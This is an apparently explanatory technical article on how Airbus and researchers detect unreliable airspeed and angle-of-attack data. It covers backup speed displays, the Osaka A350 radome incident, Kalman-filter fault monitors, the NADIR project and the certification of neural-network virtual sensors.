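Airbus developed a numerical display, the digital backup speed, for the A320 and A330. The aircraft calculates this speed mainly from angle of attack, load factor, weight and flap position, using the same relation between lift and speed that Boeing uses. The display replaces the older coloured scale, which crews could use only below 25,000 feet. *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), an Airbus brochure for airlines, describes the new display as available throughout the flight envelope.

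Airbus says the displayed speed is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit to show this. If it reads 272 knots, the real speed could be from 257 to 287, so even the second digit is uncertain. That is accurate enough to stay safe in cruise, where an A330 flies about 40 knots above its stall warning speed. The same error matters more on approach, where the margins in knots are smaller.

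Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024), a catalogue of upgrades for the A320 family, divides the change into two steps:

1. The coloured scale becomes reversible. A new pushbutton turns it on and off, so the crew can return to the ADRs when their readings recover.
2. The digital backup speed replaces the coloured bands, and the computers also use it to check the three ADRs.

The second step also makes diagnosis easier. The central screen shows the status of the three ADR speeds and the backup speed, and displays instructions for selecting the correct air data and turning on the backup speed when needed. The crew of flight 447 had no such message. Pilots of an A320 or A330 still have to move the switches themselves, while the A350 changes the source automatically. Airbus plans to give the A380 the same automatic switching.

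### What still works as the sources fail

Before the upgrade, losing two ADRs disconnected the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director's crossbars. With the digital backup speed as an independent check, the computers can trust a single remaining ADR. They can also fly on the backup speed alone or, in a much reduced form, on no air data at all:

| Air data left | What the autopilot and autothrust still do | What is lost |
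|---|---|---|
| One ADR | Both stay on, and can still follow a runway's radio beams on an ordinary instrument approach | Automatic landing |
| Only the digital backup speed | Both stay on, but only with targets that the crew select by hand; they can still follow the radio beams | Automatic landing, and automatic guidance along the programmed route |
| None | The autopilot holds level flight and heading; the autothrust sets thrust for a speed in the middle of the safe range | Everything else, including climbs, descents and approaches on autopilot; the function works only with the flaps retracted |

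In the last step, the autothrust controls speed using the pitch-and-thrust procedure that crews otherwise fly by hand, according to Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) for the A330 and A340. Since the inertial sensors still measure pitch and heading, the autopilot can keep the aircraft steady while the crew work out what has failed. They would have to take over before extending the flaps to land, but by then an ice-crystal blockage would almost certainly have melted.

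This would have suited flight 447 well, because the aircraft needed little more than level wings and a steady pitch for about a minute.

On paper, an upgraded A330 keeps more functions than an A350 when only the backup speed is left, because the A350 disconnects its autopilot. Airbus doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps its engineers thought an A350 was so unlikely to lose four sources that a simple fallback would be enough.

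Few aircraft can use all of these steps. Airbus lists Alternate Autopilot, the function that provides them, only for the A330-900, a newer version of the A330. The aircraft must also already have the digital backup speed. For the A320 family, Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) lists autopilot upgrades only for failures of the flight management system and of the units that monitor the landing gear.

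### Fixes for the crossbars and the stall warning

Other upgrades deal with faults that misled the crew of flight 447. In newer A330 guidance software, the flight director's crossbars no longer return by themselves after an automatic disconnection. If the stall warning sounds in alternate law, the crossbars and the autopilot disconnect. The autopilot also disconnects in alternate law if the speed falls 10 knots below the lowest selectable speed (VLS) or rises 6 knots above the maximum operating speed.

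On upgraded A320s with suitable air data units, the stall warning stays active in flight however low the measured speed, so the 60-knot cut-off no longer silences it. A red "STALL" message also appears on the main displays for pilots who don't notice the sound, as BEA had recommended.

### Limiting pitch when the stall protection is gone

An autopilot can't help once the pilots have disconnected it, so Airbus also developed a partial substitute for the stall protection in alternate law. The substitute limits pitch instead of angle of attack.

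The limit has two values. The nose can't rise above the higher one, θmax, even if the pilot keeps pulling the stick back. The lower one, θprot, is the highest pitch the aircraft will hold with the stick released. Both vary with altitude, and the function works only with the flaps retracted.

This protection can keep working without airspeed because it uses pitch and altitude instead. Gyroscopes measure pitch, and the altitude doesn't have to be exact. On flight 447, the false Mach number shifted the indicated altitude by only about 330 feet, which would hardly change a limit that varies gradually between sea level and 40,000 feet.

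Limiting pitch prevents steep climbs that use up speed. Flight 447 climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At a true airspeed of 461 knots, that is a climb angle of about 8.6 degrees. With thrust and drag in balance, the aircraft would lose 2.9 knots of true airspeed every second. Airbus doesn't publish the limits, but if one had held the nose at 5 degrees, with an angle of attack of 2.5 degrees, the aircraft would have climbed at 2.5 degrees and lost 0.8 knots per second, giving the pilots more than three times as long to notice the speed loss.

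The limit can't guarantee against a stall, and Airbus describes it as delaying one. An aircraft with too little thrust can slow down and sink with its nose at the permitted angle. If the nose is 5 degrees up and the aircraft is descending along a path 10 degrees below the horizon, the angle of attack is 15 degrees, well above the stall angle in cruise.

Airbus introduced the pitch limit on the A320 family (except the A318) with L104, a version of the software for the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. In November 2025 it had to withdraw that version from one model of computer, the ELAC B. An A320 had briefly pitched down with its autopilot engaged, and the investigation found that solar flares could affect this combination of hardware and software. Airbus (2025) warned operators that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

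EASA ordered airlines to replace the affected units, as AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reports. About 6,000 aircraft needed software or hardware changes, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The pitch limit wasn't listed as the cause in the alert, but aircraft that returned to an earlier software version would have lost it.

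### How many aircraft have the upgrades

The 2026 brochure gives Airbus's own figures for the share of each fleet with these functions:

| Function | A320 family | A330 | A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced autopilot availability | 52% | 25% | 91% |
| Digital backup speed | 31% | 11% | in development |
| Pitch limit in alternate law | 20% | 0% | in development |

The autopilot figures overstate how many aircraft can keep the autopilot without reliable airspeed, because they also include upgrades for failures of the flight management system and landing gear units. On the A330, the air data function requires the digital backup speed, so at most 11% of the fleet can have that function. The 52% for the A320 family may include no aircraft with the function.

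The 20% figure for the pitch limit is also hard to interpret. The brochure came out after the recall of L104 but doesn't explain whether the figure includes aircraft that had to have L104 removed. The 2026 A320 family catalogue no longer lists L104.

Airbus claims, based on in-service data, that the autopilot upgrades have cut autopilot losses after system failures by 70%. This figure covers all types of system failure, and Airbus has reported elsewhere that most of these losses come from the flight management system. The reduction could therefore be real but show very little about autopilot losses caused by air data failures.

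The company also reports that the digital backup speed function activates more than once a day across the current fleet. That suggests unreliable airspeed is a routine problem, but the brochure doesn't define an activation or distinguish brief disagreements from serious failures. The effect on accidents will take much longer to measure because Airbus counts only about one significant upset every two years.

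Airbus supplies the software free or at a reduced price to eligible airlines, and installation usually takes less than five hours. Older hardware is probably the bigger obstacle. In 2025, only about 70% of A330s had the guidance computers needed for one of the autopilot upgrades.

### The A350 that left Osaka

On 28 May 2023, an Air France A350 took off from Osaka for Paris with 323 people on board. Its weather radar failed in the climb and the crew turned back. At 03:17 UTC, as the aircraft descended towards 30,000 feet, the crew heard a thud and then a loud rush of air. The radome had collapsed. The BEA thinks a falcon had probably struck it on an earlier flight, loosening its inner skin.

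The damaged nose disturbed the air around the probes. All four sources that used pitot pressure gave false speeds at some point, though the errors came and went with angle of attack, and so with the speedbrakes and flaps. The backup speed stayed valid. BEA reconstructed the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Control law |
|---|---|---|
| 03:17 | The radome collapses, and the computers reject ADR 1 and ADR 3 within seven seconds | Normal |
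| 03:21 | The crew extend the speedbrakes, and the computers also reject the standby instrument | Alternate |
| 03:25 | ADR 1 recovers for about 40 seconds | Normal, then alternate again |
| 03:38 | ADR 1 recovers | Normal |
| 05:02 | The flaps extend, and the computers reject ADR 1 again | Alternate |
| 05:03 | ADR 3 recovers | Normal until landing at 05:24 |

The computers never rejected more than three sources at once, so the A350 never reached direct law. It spent about 19 of the remaining 127 minutes in alternate law. The captain's speed display changed source automatically 13 times, while the first officer's never did. The autopilot, autothrust and protections stayed available throughout.

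When ADR 1 failed again at 03:25 and at 05:02, the computers dropped normal law within about a second. Each time they restored it, they did so ten seconds after a source had recovered. The longer delay makes sense because a disturbed reading can briefly agree with the others by chance.

The crew did lose automatic braking for much of the flight, along with the runway overrun warning system. On the approach, the ground proximity and collision warnings also stopped working because of the airspeed monitoring.

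In a milder case, the switching went almost unnoticed. In June 2022, a China Eastern A350 left Madrid with a damaged radome, and the reading from ADR 2 slowly drifted away from the other two. The difference never exceeded about 7 knots, but the computers rejected the reading, then accepted it again during the descent, without the crew touching the air data selector.

### What the Air France crew misunderstood

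The Air France pilots recognised within a minute or so that their airspeed readings were unreliable, and guessed that the radome was the cause. They kept the automatic systems on for most of the next hour and three-quarters. Within seconds of the flaps extending, the captain's displayed speed dropped by about 30 knots and the first officer's by about 20. The crew disconnected the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and flew by hand until landing.

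BEA concluded that the pilots could have flown the approach with the automatic systems on, and that crews should prefer to do so because it leaves them more capacity for other tasks. But the pilots had some reason for their suspicion. The autopilot and autothrust were using the first officer's speed, which had just fallen by 20 knots, and they responded by adding thrust and lowering the nose. The switching was working, but it didn't reject that source until about three minutes later.

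The crew knew that the aircraft could change speed sources, but not how it did so. They were surprised to find it back in normal law at 03:50, and they noticed alternate law only once. Their limited understanding was partly due to the manual, which wrongly stated that the control laws could not reuse a rejected source and spread its description of the system over several linked pages.

The selector for the backup speed also caused confusion. It changes only the speed a pilot sees, so the autopilot can be following a different one. The crew chose the backup speed for the approach but left the ADRs on. In that configuration the A350 shows the engine-based speed at any Mach number, so they had to check that the fan speed stayed above 40%. If they had switched off all three ADRs, as the procedure required, the computers would have based the speed on either engine pressure or angle of attack,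 depending on the Mach number.

Flying by hand also meant the crew had to use the pitch-and-thrust tables, which were hard to find. Airbus had left the tables out of the procedure because it thought crews would hardly ever need them, and Air France had removed a shortcut to them from its tablets. The approach table stopped at 210 tonnes, but the aircraft weighed 248 tonnes, so the crew had to extrapolate. They had a fourth pilot available to help, which most flights don't have.

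The crew had trained on the system, but with simpler failures. In the simulator, the speed sources failed one after another and stayed failed, and the pilots saw the demonstration once. Near Osaka, the sources repeatedly failed and recovered, with a stream of messages each time. The crew told BEA that they would have been reassured by a display showing that the computers were still choosing between sources.

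Airbus corrected the manual and extended the tables to higher weights. In April 2024, it also added advice on a collapsed radome to the A350's manual of flying techniques. The errors can change with pitch or flap setting, so crews should judge which speeds are reliable only when the aircraft's path and configuration are stable.

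## Detecting several sensors that fail in the same way

A vote among sensors can't expose a fault that most of them share, as happened with the two frozen vanes on the Lufthansa A321. *Simultaneously Identifying the System Dynamics and Fault Isolation for Air Data Sensor* (Noom, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 35 incidents between 2003 and 2010 in which commercial aircraft had several air data faults at once.

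A computer can catch such a fault by comparing each sensor's reading with a predicted value instead of with the other sensors' readings. Engineers call this analytical redundancy because the extra source is a calculation. The 787's AOA speed and Airbus's digital backup speed are two examples already in service. It is difficult to make the comparison sensitive enough to catch real faults without raising false alarms, especially in changing winds.

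### Predicting what a sensor should read

The residual is the difference between a measured value and its prediction. If the sensor works and the prediction is good, the residual stays close to zero.

In *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, Raab and Fezans (2024) calculated three residuals for the angle-of-attack vane of an A320 owned by DLR, the German aerospace centre. All the sensors were working during the flights, so any large residual would have been a false alarm.

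| Prediction | What it uses | Largest false residual |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial angle | The aircraft's motion relative to the ground, and its attitude | About 2° in a banked turn in a 42-knot wind |
| Lift-based angle | Dynamic pressure, acceleration, weight and a model of the wing's lift | Nearly 2° close to the stall |
| Rate of change of the angle | Rotation rates and accelerations | About 1° per second in abrupt pitching |

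The lift model that Raab and Fezans fitted to data from more than 360 manoeuvres contains only linear terms, but the real lift curve flattens as the wing nears the stall. In one test, the calculated angle of attack therefore came out too low as the aircraft slowed from 133 to 112 knots and the actual angle rose from about 9 to 17.5 degrees. The system in Boeing's patent turns off its comparison near the stall, but Raab and Fezans think simply disabling the monitor is not an option, because a real fault would matter then too.

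The rate residual needs no lift model, so its threshold can be tight. But in smooth, level flight the angle of attack barely changes, so a frozen vane looks like a working one. A little turbulence or a small manoeuvre is enough to reveal the fault. Raab and Fezans suggest using the lift-based residual in steady flight and the rate residual in manoeuvres. This is sensible, though they had not yet tested how well either residual detects a real fault.

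### Threshold and confirmation time

A monitor raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold for long enough. Suppose it calculates an airspeed residual once a second, and that in fault-free flight the residual varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 5 knots. Ice then makes the airspeed readings 15 knots too low for 10 seconds. The table shows how different settings would perform:

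| Threshold | Seconds in a row | False alarms in fault-free flight | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kt | 1 | about 156 an hour | almost none |
| 10 kt | 3 | one every 3 hours | 2% |
| 10 kt | 5 | one every 1,500 hours | 24% |
| 15 kt | 1 | about 10 an hour | 0.1% |
| 15 kt | 3 | one every 14,000 hours | 49% |
| 15 kt | 5 | one every 2 billion hours | 89% |

None of these settings is good. Even the setting that gives one false alarm every 14,000 hours would produce about 70 in a million hours of flying, and it misses half the faults. Better performance requires a more accurate prediction, which reduces the random variation and allows a lower threshold.

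The example also overstates the benefit of the confirmation time, because it treats each second's error as independent of the last. An error caused by wind can persist for many seconds, so it may still be present after a slightly longer wait.

*Real-Time Fault-Tolerant Moving Horizon Air Data Estimation for the RECONFIGURE Benchmark* (Wan and Keviczky, 2018) uses a slightly different rule. For each sensor, the computer calculates the root-mean-square residual over a sliding window and declares a fault when it has exceeded the threshold a set number of times within the window. The computer tests each sensor separately against the prediction, so it can reject two or even all three.

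Even before it rejects any sensor, the method weights each one in proportion to one over the square of its residual, so sensors with large residuals count for less. If the good sensor's residual is 2 knots and the two bad ones have residuals of 8, the good one gets 89% of the weight. A median vote would have chosen a bad value. But the weighting works only while the prediction is right. If false readings have already pulled the prediction towards them, the good sensor will have the large residual.

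### A Kalman filter in four steps

Many monitors use a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement and weights each by its expected accuracy. Suppose the filter tracks airspeed and its last estimate was 272 knots:

1. **Predict.** The accelerometers show no change of speed, so the prediction is 272 knots again, with an uncertainty of 2 knots.
2. **Compare.** The airspeed reading is 268 knots, with an uncertainty of 4 knots. The residual is −4 knots.
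3. **Weigh.** The filter squares the two uncertainties and finds the prediction's share of the total: 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2. This is the gain.
4. **Correct.** The filter moves its estimate by 0.2 times the residual, to 271.2 knots. The uncertainty falls to 1.8 knots, and the cycle starts again.

With the same figures, the expected residual is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 knots, so a residual of 4 knots is normal. A half-blocked probe reading 194 knots would produce a residual of 78 knots, 17 times the expected size.

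The filter's estimate can also move toward a faulty sensor's reading. If the gain stayed at 0.2 and the reading stayed at 194 knots, each correction would remove a fifth of the residual, and after ten corrections the estimate would be within about 8 knots of the faulty reading. A slow drift is harder to detect, because a reading that fell by half a knot per cycle would never produce a residual above 2.5 knots.

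### Two filters with different assumptions

One solution is to run two Kalman filters on the same data, one built for working sensors and the other for faulty ones. Lu, van Kampen and colleagues (2021) describe a version for air data in *Air Data Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis in the Presence of Atmospheric Turbulence*. Both filters estimate true airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side) and the aircraft's attitude. The fault filter also estimates an error in each of the three air data measurements. It can therefore attribute a low reading at normal airspeed to a sensor error, which the no-fault filter can't do.

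After each measurement, the computer updates the probability of a fault:

new p = f₁p / (f₁p + f₀(1 − p))

Here p is the previous probability of a fault, and f₁ and f₀ measure how well the fault and no-fault filters predicted the reading. For a single measurement, f is proportional to exp(−r²/2s²)/s, where r is the filter's residual and s is the residual's expected standard deviation.

Suppose the probability of a fault starts at 1%. On the first reading, the no-fault filter has a residual of 10 knots, compared with an expected size of about 4, and the fault filter has a residual of 2 knots, compared with an expected size of about 5. The probability of a fault rises to 15%. If the next two readings give the same residuals, it rises to 74% and then 98%. Lu and colleagues declare a fault when the fault filter becomes the more probable one, which happens here on the second reading.

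When both filters fit the measurements perfectly, the no-fault filter becomes more probable because its prediction was narrower. The computer also restarts the less probable filter from the other's estimates, so that a filter whose estimates have become inaccurate is ready for the next change.

Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser, in *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*, tested a similar pair of filters on a simulated Cessna Citation business jet. They added several kinds of airspeed fault to a ten-minute flight. Without measurement noise, the filters detected a sudden error of about 2 metres per second at once. They took 30 seconds to detect a slow drift, but the error had reached only 0.2 metres per second by then, if the paper gives the drift's slope in metres per second per second.

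The filters had more trouble with a reading that froze and later recovered. The probability calculation sometimes failed, which left spikes in the corrected airspeed. In the test with a sudden error, adding noise also caused many false alarms, and the probability did not change when the fault began. The corrected airspeed still stayed close to the true value. These filters were thus better at estimating airspeed than at deciding whether a sensor had failed.

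### Why wind looks like a sensor fault

An aircraft's airspeed is its ground speed plus the headwind. If the airspeed reading drops by 30 knots and the ground speed doesn't change, the headwind may have dropped by 30 knots or the probes may be partly blocked. The two speeds alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

More equations help only if they add information that distinguishes the two. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 40 papers and distinguishes two main kinds of model. A kinematic model describes how the aircraft moves, using measured accelerations, rotation rates and ground speed. It needs no data on the wing or the engines, which probably explains its popularity. But the accelerations are inputs to the model, so it can't be used to check whether they fit the airspeed.

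A dynamic model also calculates the forces on the aircraft. Like the 787's AOA speed, it can use lift to tell a real loss of airspeed from a blocked probe, but it needs the aircraft's weight and an accurate model of its aerodynamics. (Noom and colleagues try to avoid a ready-made model by estimating the aircraft's behaviour and the sensor fault together. Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis*, instead train their estimators on about 100 hours of flight tests.)

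Several of the reviewed methods treat the wind as constant or slowly changing, but even a constant wind can produce a false residual, like the one of 2 degrees in DLR's banked turn. If an aircraft flies at a true airspeed of 300 knots in a 30-knot crosswind, the wind is purely sideways to the aircraft while its wings are level. When the aircraft banks 20 degrees, about 10 knots of the wind act at right angles to its floor. This shifts the inertial angle of attack by about 2 degrees, although the real one barely changes.

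A threshold that tolerated that turn would exceed the A330's 1.5-degree margin to the stall warning in cruise. A longer confirmation time wouldn't help either, because the error lasts as long as the turn.

If a filter also estimates wind, a sensor fault can appear as wind in its estimate. In BEA's example of an obstructed probe, a filter that doesn't limit its wind estimate could include the false 249-knot tailwind, and the residual would disappear.

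Wan and Keviczky therefore limit the wind speed that their filter allows. If the limit were a tailwind of 150 knots, a ground speed of 431 knots would imply a true airspeed of at least 281 knots, and the false reading of 182 knots would leave a residual of 99 knots. They implemented the method with the software blocks that Airbus uses for its flight control computers and confirmed that it could run in real time. The limits help most with large errors, though, because a false drop of 30 knots would look like ordinary wind.

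Lu and colleagues instead make the filter adjust to turbulence. When recent residuals grow, the filter increases its estimate of the disturbances and gives more weight to the measurements. This adjustment uses the fault filter's residuals, presumably because that filter has already accounted for part of any sensor error. They tested the method in simulated turbulence, including a case close to a thunderstorm, and on recordings from a business jet in real turbulence.

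### The NADIR project

EASA commissioned the NADIR (New Air Data Monitoring) research project after several safety events in which a common cause affected two or more air data measurements. Existing checks did not detect the errors, and according to the EASA project page, the flight control laws could then use false airspeeds or angles of attack.

According to EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*, Airbus held the €760,000 contract, with Delft University of Technology as its partner. DLR and Delft presented possible solutions at the first workshop. The contract was due to end in November 2024, but the final event took place on 27 May 2026.

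The plan was to collect realistic faults from failure analyses, incidents and airlines' flight data, then try the most promising monitors on an Airbus simulator. Several sensors may fail at once with matching errors, and the causes of interest include contaminated probes, severe damage to the fuselage and damage during maintenance. EASA also required that the new monitors not reduce the availability of the existing control laws, since a false alarm could cause an aircraft with no fault to lose normal law.

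Philippe Goupil, the project's manager at Airbus, describes the fault-free tests in a document dated 23 June 2026. Goupil (2026), in *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*, requires that a monitor raise no alarm in any of them:

- **Recorded flights.** These include flight close to or in a stall, steady sideslip, and air pressure and temperature far from the standard atmosphere. Engineers also alter the recorded spoiler positions, to see whether a wrong input misleads the monitor.
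- **Simulated manoeuvres.** The pilot holds the stick fully back for 10 seconds and releases it, then does the same with the stick fully forward. Other tests use small stick movements, or accelerate and slow the aircraft by about 1 knot per second.
- **Simulated winds.** Headwind and tailwind gusts reach 30 knots within 2 seconds and last 5 seconds. Slower changes include 90 knots in 190 seconds and 180 knots in 760 seconds.
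- **Steady cruise.** A very long, uneventful flight checks that the monitor's calculations don't gradually drift or get stuck at a limit.

At 35,000 feet, a 30-knot gust changes calibrated airspeed by about 20 knots. That is more than the 15-knot fault in the example above, so a monitor that did not account for wind could easily raise a false alarm.

Goupil also includes four winds that Airbus reconstructed from real flights. In one, updraughts and downdraughts in a cloud injured cabin crew within 3 or 4 seconds. In another, a strong tailwind and sinking air raised the angle of attack during a descent until the stall protection came on. The tailwind case is the most revealing of the four, because a monitor that misclassified the wind as a vane fault could remove a protection that the aircraft needed.

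These tests are much tougher than those in many academic papers, which use constant winds, but Goupil acknowledges that they can't cover every combination of aircraft, weather and manoeuvre. Passing them would also provide little evidence about very rare false alarms. If a monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 hours of representative flight, its true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours at the usual 95% confidence level.

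The document specifies the tests but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the monitors. EASA announced that the invitation-only May event would present the project's final results and conclusions.

### Three estimators in parallel at Delft

The Delft master's thesis *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures in Aircraft Air Data* (Porcescu, 2026) tests one design against fault scenarios that Airbus defined. The captain's, first officer's and standby channels each have their own pair of filters. Each pair checks its channel for faults and estimates the true airspeed and angle of attack. The computer then takes the median of the three channels' estimates.

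In Porcescu's design, each channel corrects its own errors before the vote, so two matching sensor errors don't necessarily decide the result. If ice halves the impact pressure in two probes, both raw readings might be 194 knots, but each channel's filter could still produce an estimate close to 272 knots.

The scenarios include simultaneous blockages, frozen signals and constant errors. Porcescu ran the method in real time on Airbus's detailed simulator and reports that it isolated the faults and recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack, even with all the physical sensors compromised in different ways. This is the most direct evidence so far that such filters can work when every sensor is wrong. But the evidence comes from simulation, and the abstract gives no detection times or false-alarm rates. The full thesis is under embargo until March 2028.

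The three estimators are also not independent. All three use the same kind of kinematic model and are exposed to the same gusts, so a gust that one pair of filters wrongly registers as a fault may well cause the same error in the other two pairs, and the median would then be wrong as well.

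## Machine-learning virtual sensors and the path to certification

The filters in the Delft thesis estimate air data from equations that engineers wrote. A neural network can instead learn the relation between an aircraft's motion and its angle of attack from recorded data, without an explicit model of the wing. Such networks have done well in narrow tests, but they are hardest to certify as inputs to the flight controls, where a wrong value can do the most harm.

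### How a network learns an angle of attack

Lerro and Battipede (2021), in *Safety Analysis of a Certifiable Air Data System Based on Synthetic Sensors*, describe a network from the Politecnico di Torino that estimates angle of attack and sideslip on small fly-by-wire aircraft without vanes. For angle of attack, it starts from a rough physical estimate and learns only a correction:

α = (θ − γ) + Δα

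Here θ is the pitch angle, γ is the angle of the flight path and Δα is the network's output. If the nose is 5 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 2 degrees, the rough estimate is 3 degrees. If an accurate test vane reads 3.4 degrees, the right correction is 0.4 degrees. For sideslip, the rough estimate is the sideways acceleration divided by the impact pressure, times a constant for the aircraft.

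The network has 16 inputs: true airspeed, the rough angle, three accelerations, pitch and bank, three rotation rates, and six control settings such as elevator and throttle. Each of its 24 "neurons" multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The output is a weighted sum of the 24 results plus another constant. A network with one output therefore has 433 adjustable numbers.

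Training such a network usually goes like this:

1. Engineers fly an aircraft with an accurate reference sensor, often a vane on a boom ahead of the disturbed air. The flights should cover the speeds, weights and manoeuvres the virtual sensor will meet in service.
2. They set aside some of the data for validation and testing.
3. The network calculates a correction for each remaining sample, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error.
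4. When the error on the validation data stops falling, more training would mostly fit noise, so the engineers stop and freeze the weights.
5. They measure the error on the test data.

How engineers split flight data between training and testing has a large effect on the test results. Samples a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so testing a network on held-out pieces of its training flights mainly measures how well it fills gaps. Testing it on whole flights it has never processed, in different weather and at different aircraft weights, is harder and much more informative.

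The choice of error measure also matters, because a sensor with a mean error of 0.4 degrees can still occasionally be wrong by 3 degrees, which is twice the A330's 1.5-degree margin in cruise.

### What the Torino sensor still needs from the pitot probe

The rough estimate, like any inertial angle of attack, is wrong in rising or sinking air. If a small aircraft flies at 150 knots through air rising steadily at 2 metres per second, θ − γ is about 1.5 degrees too low. The network can correct some of this error because airspeed and acceleration together indicate the wing's lift coefficient, which varies with angle of attack.

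But the network's inputs don't include weight or flap setting. At a lift coefficient of 0.5, which typically rises by 0.1 per degree of angle of attack, an aircraft that is 10% heavier needs another half a degree. The network would have to infer this difference from its other inputs, such as the elevator and throttle settings.

True airspeed is one of the inputs, so the sensor also depends on the pitot probe. Lerro and Battipede count both flow angles as lost when the system loses dynamic pressure. Replacing an airliner's vanes with this network would therefore remove the fallback that the Airbus backup speed scale provides when the probes are blocked. The network makes more sense as an addition to the vanes, because it has no moving parts that can freeze, and it might have exposed the two stuck vanes on the Lufthansa A321.

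The Torino group and its partners built the sensor into a complete unit in a European project called MIDAS. CORDIS's *Modular and Integrated Digital Probe for SAT Aircraft Air Data System* covers the work up to April 2022. The unit combines a pitot-static probe and a temperature probe with the network's estimates of the two angles, and it needs no pneumatic tubing through the aircraft. It draws up to 200 watts with the heaters on, and the project reports that it weighs 38% less than an equivalent traditional system.

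The team fed simulated pressures into the probe on a test bench, ran environmental tests, and studied how wind and input errors affect the angles. CORDIS reports that they tested the sensor design "with available data", but gives no error figures and doesn't specify whether the training and test data came from the same flights. It also reports no flight test of the finished unit. MIDAS showed that a company could build such a device, but its published summary contains little evidence of how accurate the angles are.

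Lerro and Battipede wrote in 2021 that no certified synthetic air data sensors were in civil use. The 787's calculated airspeed seems to contradict this, so perhaps they meant only machine-learning sensors.

### Speed and angle from a vibrating skin

A sensor on the inside of an aircraft's skin has no opening for ice to block. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*. Turbulent air close to the skin makes it vibrate, and the vibration changes with airspeed and angle of attack. Piezoelectric tiles, which produce a voltage when they bend, detect the vibration.

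The researchers put a hollow steel cone about half a metre long in a wind tunnel at Mach 5 and Mach 8. They used one row of 48 tiles, sampled 250,000 times a second. A network with about 200,000 adjustable numbers took in 16 milliseconds of signal at a time. They trained it on seven runs with the cone pointing straight into the flow, to estimate speed alone, and then on nine runs at other angles, to estimate both speed and angle. The researchers also smoothed the output by taking the median of six estimates in a row:

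| Error on the test data | Raw output | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed error, seven straight runs | 2.7 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| Mean angle error, nine angled runs | 0.50° | 0.44° |
| Angle error that 90% of estimates stay within | 1.13° | 1.04° |
| Largest angle error | 4.0° | 1.6° |
| Largest speed error, nine angled runs | 94 m/s | 7 m/s |

The test data came from the same runs as the training data. Each of the nine runs lasted 16 seconds, and the researchers held back the middle 1.6 seconds for testing. The mean angle error of 0.44 degrees was therefore calculated from about 14 seconds of data, or some 150 smoothed estimates. In three of the runs the angle never changed, so the network was tested on the same condition it had trained on.

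When the conditions did change during a run, the errors were larger, and they generally grew as the researchers held back more of the middle. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the network may partly have recognised individual runs, each with its own pressure and temperature, instead of learning how vibration depends on speed. They propose checking this by training on some runs and testing on others.

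The tunnel has no direct speed sensor, so the 2.3 metres per second error is the difference between the network's estimate and a calculated speed. That calculated speed may itself be off by about 7%, or roughly 75 metres per second here, so the network's true error could be much larger.

An airliner is very different from a thick steel cone at Mach 5. Its skin is thinner, and it also shakes with the engines and the air conditioning. The idea is still attractive because it doesn't need a pitot probe or a vane. Earlier researchers tried something similar with fibre-optic strain sensors. Smith and colleagues cite Wada and others, who used a neural network to estimate a wing's loads from strain and flap angle, and then the angle of attack from the loads.

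The whole Sandia experiment produced just over four minutes of data, compared with the roughly 100 hours of flight tests that Lima Lopes and colleagues used.

### How rarely a system may fail

Aviation regulators sort failures by their effects and allow the worst ones only very rarely. The table gives the usual limits for a large airliner, along with the assurance level, which sets how rigorously a company must develop and check the software or electronics:

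| Failure class | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or a much busier crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Flight testing alone can't demonstrate the last figure. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without that failure, ten times the 300 million hours over which Airbus counted frozen vanes. Engineers therefore calculate hardware failure rates from those of the parts, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep mistakes out of software.

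Lerro and Battipede did this calculation for their air data system. The company designing the aircraft had set two limits, which are looser than an airliner's because the aircraft is small. A wrong angle of attack without any warning could occur at most once in a million flight hours. If the system announced that it had lost the angle, the limit was once in 100,000. For the unannounced failure, they added up the parts:

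| Source of failure | Failures per million flight hours |
|---|---|
| Pitot probe heater | 68 |
| Pitot tube and mounting | 0.7 |
| Ducts and power cable | 0.2 |
| Pressure sensor | 0.1 |
| Data from the flight control computer | less than 0.1 |
| Both computer boards at once | 0.0004 |
| Errors by the neural network | not counted |
| **Total** | **69** |

The system would fail about once in 14,500 hours, 69 times as often as the limit allows. The heater would cause almost all of these failures. Lerro and Battipede conclude that a single unit can't meet the limit and that the quickest fix is to install more than one.

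The figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because a broken heater does no harm in warm, dry air. It also leaves out degraded performance, since the analysis covers only working hardware and lost functions. For example, the total doesn't include an estimated angle that is 3 degrees wrong because the training flights never covered that manoeuvre.

Extra units would help protect against heater failures but not against the network's errors. If two units failed independently, both would be wrong in about 5 of every billion hours. But two copies of the same network, given the same inputs, make the same mistakes. This would be a common-cause failure in software, which a vote between the copies couldn't detect.

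### Why a learned function doesn't trace to requirements

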